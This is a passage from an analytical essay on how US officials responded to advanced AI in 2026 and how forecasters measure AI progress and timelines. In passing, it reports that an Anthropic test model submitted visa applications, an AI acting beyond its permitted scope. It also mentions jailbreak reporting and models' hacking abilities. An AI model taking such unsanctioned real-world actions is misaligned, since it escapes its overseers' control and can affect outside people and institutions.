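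Arnold & Porter warns that a company that breaks these promises could face a lawsuit for deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it has misled investors. The government gave up almost nothing, so the accord is better evidence of what worries the companies than of what worries officials. The widely known July break-ins are enough to explain the promise about hacking.

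At the December meeting, officials repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." This may be more informative than the new name, because the government has its own code-breakers at the NSA, and an official who wanted attention for AI would have had reason to sound alarmed. But officials also have an interest in preventing panic, and the statement is about cryptography, not general intelligence.

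### The new task forces

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Trump told them in the announcement to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. They also handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and religious organisations.

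On 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The warning came after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But officials discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

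Michael's job is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require them to, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and fellow House Democrat Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a public-relations exercise.

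The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force coordinates investigations, recommends enforcement priorities and develops guidance for prosecutors. It focuses mainly on people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, criminal gangs and fraudsters. It takes over the work of an Artificial Intelligence Task Force from January, so someone counting new offices could easily count the same work twice.

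The table separates the new names from any new resources or authority.

| Step | Money | Staff | Powers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | None | None | None over companies | None |
| White House accord | None from the government | Auditors and teams that the companies hire | None, since it is voluntary | None for officials |
| Super Intelligence Force | None announced | Led by officials with other jobs | None so far | None announced, but it plans to collect incident reports |
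| Justice Department task force | None announced | Representatives of existing divisions | May ask prosecutors to notify it about AI cases | None |

Even the Justice Department's notification process may have little effect. The National Law Review finds no express requirement that prosecutors get the task force's approval, though it expects the extra step to slow investigations.

The planned reporting system is the most substantial item. If companies use it, officials will hear about some incidents before the public does, which will make their later behaviour more informative. The system didn't exist when officials chose the new name, so it can't explain that choice.

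### Guardrails and brakes

Trump's other statements in September make it hard to read the name as a warning. By the middle of the month, according to Axios, he had rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 26 September, two weeks after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On the day he signed the order and the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

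These statements, like the name, are only talk. A president who expected superintelligence soon might oppose slowing AI development so that the US could build it first. His administration had also become more willing to review new models since May. But a forecaster who counts the name as evidence that officials expect superintelligence has to explain why they aren't acting more as if they expect it.

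### Why word counts stopped working

Researchers sometimes measure official interest in a subject by counting how often it appears in government documents. This method no longer works for superintelligence after 29 September 2026.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that federal agencies publish 10,000 documents about AI every month and that 20 of them discuss superintelligence in the old sense. After the order, 8,000 use the new name. A count of documents using the term would rise 400-fold, from 20 to 8,000, even though no official had changed their mind. If genuine interest in superintelligence then doubled, from 20 documents to 40, the count would rise by at most another 0.25%, too little to notice. A researcher who counted "artificial intelligence" instead would see an apparent collapse in official interest in AI.

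Clayton's own office has to follow the order, and its next Annual Threat Assessment is due in 2027. Anyone who repeats Klippenstein's search may then find "Super Intelligence" throughout, even if the agencies' views on AI haven't changed since 2026.

The term may also spread through company documents. Arnold & Porter advises firms to word their government proposals carefully, and reports that in October Trump called people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the SEC would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge. But the SEC could also pressure companies by questioning their filings. Musk has already corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a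 White House event.

The capital letters and the space in "Super Intelligence" could help a researcher separate the official name from the older term, but not reliably. Listeners can't hear the difference in a speech, and officials who want to discuss superintelligence in the older sense now have no separate word for it. It is safer to read the passages and count only those about AI that far exceeds human ability. This is slow, but it would have given a better answer even before the order.

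### What Clayton's appointment could mean

The best argument for taking the Force seriously is that Trump put an intelligence chief, Clayton, in charge. He would be a natural person to lead the response if the classified tests of models' hacking abilities had revealed something alarming. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and Trump could have chosen less busy people if he had wanted only publicity.

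Trump may instead have wanted someone who knew how to supervise large companies without taking them over. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, and the accord's internal controls, outside auditors and board committees resemble those that public companies use for their accounts. Hindustan Times reports that he expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue and has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. The vice chairs, who head the FTC and the personnel office, also fit this explanation better, since they would be unlikely choices to handle a secret emergency.

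The Force's report could help decide between the two explanations. The incidents of 2026 would be enough to explain a recommendation that companies be required to report break-ins. A proposal to limit the use of AI to build better AI, or a request for a large and permanent staff to test models, would be much stronger evidence that officials were worried about superintelligence itself. Under its charter, the Force must also consider the harm excessive regulation could do, so it may recommend neither. If the White House keeps the report secret, the best remaining clue would be an unexplained, costly restriction soon after 12 February.

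## What forecasters measure instead

The Super Intelligence Force will not report until February 2027, but AI forecasters already have plenty of other evidence. They mostly measure how long a task AI can finish, how well it scores across many tests, how much research it does for its developers and how much customers pay for it. All of these measurements have serious faults. Even so, none of the best-known forecasts uses government attention as a formal input, although some forecasters try to predict that attention.

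### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. "Length" means the time a skilled human needs, so a model with a ten-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for ten hours. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. For a task that takes a human time t and a model with time horizon h:

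probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The exponent b sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would be at least 80% reliable only on tasks of an hour or less.

METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. In METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the horizon grows 8-fold in a year, compared with 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

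METR is also running out of long tasks. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, so the measurement started to fail with Mythos, the model that alarmed officials. METR also lacks the capacity to test every release, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

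### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. A simple average would be unfair to a model that had taken only the hardest tests, so Epoch estimates the capability of each model, C, and the difficulty of each benchmark, D, at the same time:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because models take overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch can compare two models that share none.

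OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and that progress was much slower before the spring of 2024.

No point on the scale corresponds to superintelligence. The index also needs a steady supply of harder tests. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, QbitAI reported.

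People can also agree about future benchmark scores but disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI points out that someone may expect scores to rise quickly but still expect AGI late, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

### AI's share of AI research

Many forecasters treat AI's ability to do AI research as the most important indicator, because it might let AI speed up its own development. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because engineers still decide what code to write.

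Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, avoids part of this problem. An uplift of 2 means engineers code twice as fast. In a randomised trial with tools from early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. These estimates differ so much that nobody can be confident of the true figure.

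Even if AI makes coding much faster, research might speed up only modestly. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast. Coding then takes an eighth of the original total time and everything else still takes half, so the whole job takes 62.5% as long and research goes 1.6 times as fast.

In an independent test in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap. They gave AI agents unpublished research questions from two machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

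### Revenue

Customers have less reason than developers to exaggerate what AI can do, so their spending is a useful check. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. In late September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure close to $70 billion.

A company can raise revenue without making a better model, for example by using more of its computing power to serve customers and less for research. Revenue can also fail to reflect the most important advances, because developers may use their best models internally before selling them.

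### How the AI Futures Project gets a date

The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses these indicators to forecast dates. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group estimated when the automated coder will arrive in three ways, using coding uplift, time horizon and revenue.

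It prefers uplift. The simplest version of the method assumes that the extra speed from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The extra speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. That would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

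Other plausible inputs give quite different dates:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32, from the group's full model | September 2028 |
| 4, from Anthropic's staff | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
| 1.04, METR's lowest figure | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

Current uplift matters more than the threshold. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's uplift figures rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the extra speed doubled about every two months. Part of that rise may come from comparing different groups, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos was unusually good, and Kokotajlo lengthened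 it again to account for other researchers' opinions.

A worse problem with the time-horizon method is that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether each doubling comes faster than the one before. *AI 2027* started from a horizon of 30 minutes and assumed that an automated coder would need a horizon of a little over a year. From 30 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours is about 12 doublings, which take 48 months at a steady four months each. *AI 2027* also assumed that each doubling would be 15% easier than the last, which is very hard to test. If that makes each one 15% shorter, the same 12 doublings take only 23 months.

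For the revenue method, the group fits a curve relating the leading company's revenue to the Epoch index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group then guesses how much that company will earn when the automated coder arrives.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident because he saw the methods as independent. They aren't fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs to all three, and the group admits that it could have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The agreement is still some evidence, since the methods could have given very different dates.

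The automated coder wouldn't be superintelligent. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence to follow it by about a year, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected about two years. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, lower than the 70% he got from the model, partly because the model might be missing something.

None of the three methods uses government attention as an input. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, without citing government attention as a reason. Over the next four months, the White House warned the banks about Mythos, signed an order on testing models and had Fable 5 switched off. In August, the group reported that its forecasts had moved only slightly earlier.

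### Metaculus and the expert panel

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make and revise forecasts. On 26 July 2026, its median date for "weakly general AI" was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. To qualify, one system must pass a type of Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median for a harder question about the first general AI system, which must also assemble a model car, was October 2032.

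Neither set of conditions mentions governments. Official attention may still have influenced some forecasters, but it can't have dominated the result. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved later. In April 2026, the AI Futures forecasts moved earlier. If forecasters treated a surge of official attention as strong evidence, both should have moved earlier. The comparison is rough, because a system could be excellent at coding and still fail to meet the Metaculus conditions if it played an Atari game badly.

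The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts when they expect AGI. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions, was 2047. The institute's definition is demanding, since AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

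The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, the overall probability reaches 50% only after 2050, at the date by which 62.5% of the arrivals would have happened (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). But the institute thinks recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It combines its experts' judgments without a formula, so nobody can say exactly how much weight they gave to governments.

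### Aschenbrenner's forecast about Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted how the government would react to AI as well as how the technology would develop. In "The Project", part IV of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he compared AI to the early weeks of Covid-19, when American officials did little until the danger was obvious, and Congress then spent trillions of dollars. He expected scientists, executives and officials to form a consensus as models improved. He thought a frightening demonstration would help, such as AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems on its own.

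He thought Washington's mood would become "somber" around 2026 or 2027. He expected that a government project to build superintelligence would be under way between late 2026 and 2028, that the leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

Aschenbrenner's prediction that the mood in government would turn somber has held up fairly well. Officials were clearly frightened by what Mythos could do, and hacking was one of the two triggers he named. But Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, which doesn't fit a somber mood. By early December 2026, the companies hadn't merged and Congress hadn't provided the trillions he predicted. The project still has until 2028, so it is too early to call that prediction wrong. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach similarly concluded in May that the forecasts about technology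 had done better than those about government.

Aschenbrenner was right that official attention follows visible improvement in AI. In his account, it often comes late and clumsily. He used the Uranium Committee's $6,000 as an example of how slow a government can be even when the scientists are right.

His critics had a mixed record too. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that language models couldn't reason, and cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43%. The best models now score about 98%. His warning about a race for superintelligence has held up better. He wrote that if leaders believe the race will be decided within a few years, they could rationalise almost anything to win it. A forecast can therefore cause government attention even if it is wrong.

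### The government in "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said they tried to describe what they thought most likely for both timing and government involvement. In the story, officials get involved because AI improves and because the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, briefs them to stay on good terms.

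The steps are specific enough to compare with events. The dates in the table come from the scenario's text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Step in the scenario | Scenario's date | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China begins to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | No sign of it, according to the AI Futures Project |
| The Pentagon quietly contracts directly with the leading company | Late 2026 | The Pentagon announced contracts with four AI companies in mid-2025 |
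| Officials see an unreleased model and care most about hacking | February 2027 | This happened with Mythos in spring 2026 |
| Military and intelligence staff join the company's security team | February 2027 | Nothing public |
| The president and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent | May 2027 | Nothing public |

American officials therefore took some of the steps early, but AI progressed more slowly than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by August the group had raised this to between 70% and 90%. The group grades its predictions by comparing the scenario's figures for computing power, revenue, benchmark scores and other measures with the real ones. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, the graders explained that coding uplift looked especially slow mostly because they had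 lowered their estimate of where it started.

Estimating the arrival of superintelligence from the scenario's politics would give a much earlier date than estimating it from the technology. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's authors, the government "wakes up in early 2027" and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. A reader who equated the reaction to Mythos with that awakening could expect superintelligence by about spring 2027. The scenario's authors rely on the technology, and in August Kokotajlo still expected even the automated coder only around 2028.

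A scenario written by picking the most likely outcome each month might miss sudden government action. Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The writer would always leave it out, yet over two years it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once. The order that took Fable 5 offline was the kind of event a careful scenario could easily omit.

The group's largest error was predicting that people would name AI as a major problem much more often in surveys. The survey it chose showed no increase, yet AI was a major concern in November's midterm exit poll. Researchers can get very different answers about public attention depending on what they ask.

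### Counting official attention

Stanford University's annual AI Index report counts how often politicians mention AI in national legislatures. Its 2024 edition found 1,247 mentions in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, an increase of 74%. The 2025 edition, which covered 75 countries, found a further rise of 21% in 2024. It also counted new American federal regulations related to AI, which rose from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024.

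ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, is the obvious explanation for the jump in 2023. OpenAI had already been selling developers access to similar models for months, so the launch increased AI's public visibility much more than its capabilities. GPT-4, a real improvement, followed in March 2023. In November 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release and nearly eight after GPT-4's, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes the same month.

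| Period | Capability | Official attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | Time horizon already doubling about every seven months | No worldwide jump like that of 2023 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 becomes public in March | Mentions in legislatures up 74%, and the Bletchley summit in November |
| 2024 | Epoch's index speeds up from about April | Growth in mentions slows to 21%, but American regulations more than double |

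Large language models had improved for years before most legislators noticed, and the most obvious trigger for their attention was a popular product. In 2024, AI progress sped up while growth in legislative mentions slowed. Regulation kept growing because agencies need time to write rules, so it lags further behind capability than speeches do.

These annual counts don't show the order of events within a year, and the two editions give different totals for 2023. Mentions have also risen about ninefold since 2016, so they will appear related to anything else that rose steadily over the same period. Comparing sudden jumps, such as those around ChatGPT and Mythos, is more informative. In both cases, most of the official reaction followed a company's announcement.

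### When attention changes the date

Government attention can also change how fast AI develops, as well as being evidence of it. Government money could speed up AI, as it did the atomic bomb, but private spending is already enormous. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so an extra government grant would matter much less than it did in 1942.

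Chip controls can slow one country without delaying superintelligence everywhere. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI and that its best models are about seven months behind. If an American company reaches superintelligence first, the controls may hardly affect the date, or could bring it forward by leaving more chips for American buyers.

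Reviews and short pauses have little effect on forecasts measured in years. A 30-day review can delay a product's release while its developer keeps using the model for research. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, about 2% of the 21-month wait in Kokotajlo's forecast.

A lasting limit on computing power would matter far more. If it lengthened the doubling time in his simple calculation from five months to ten, the automated coder would arrive in early 2030 instead of May 2028. The AI Futures Project has rebuilt its model to estimate the effect of such limits. According to a summary by the AI Futures Project, senior defence officials in *AI 2027* help decide whether to slow down or keep racing, and they would lose power by slowing down.

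Since August the group has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, which leaves out any government slowdown. A forecast of what will happen has to account for a possible slowdown. Halstead gives a 60% chance that an automated coder will arrive by January 2030 if there is no slowdown. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would lower that chance to 20% (both numbers are invented). The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%.

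Suppose governments pass a strict limit on computing power, and this persuades the forecaster that AI is more advanced than the public knew. The forecaster raises the probability of reaching the milestone from 60% to 70% if there is no slowdown, and from 20% to 30% if there is one. But the law makes a slowdown certain, so the overall probability falls from 48% to 30%, even though the forecaster now thinks AI is closer to the milestone.
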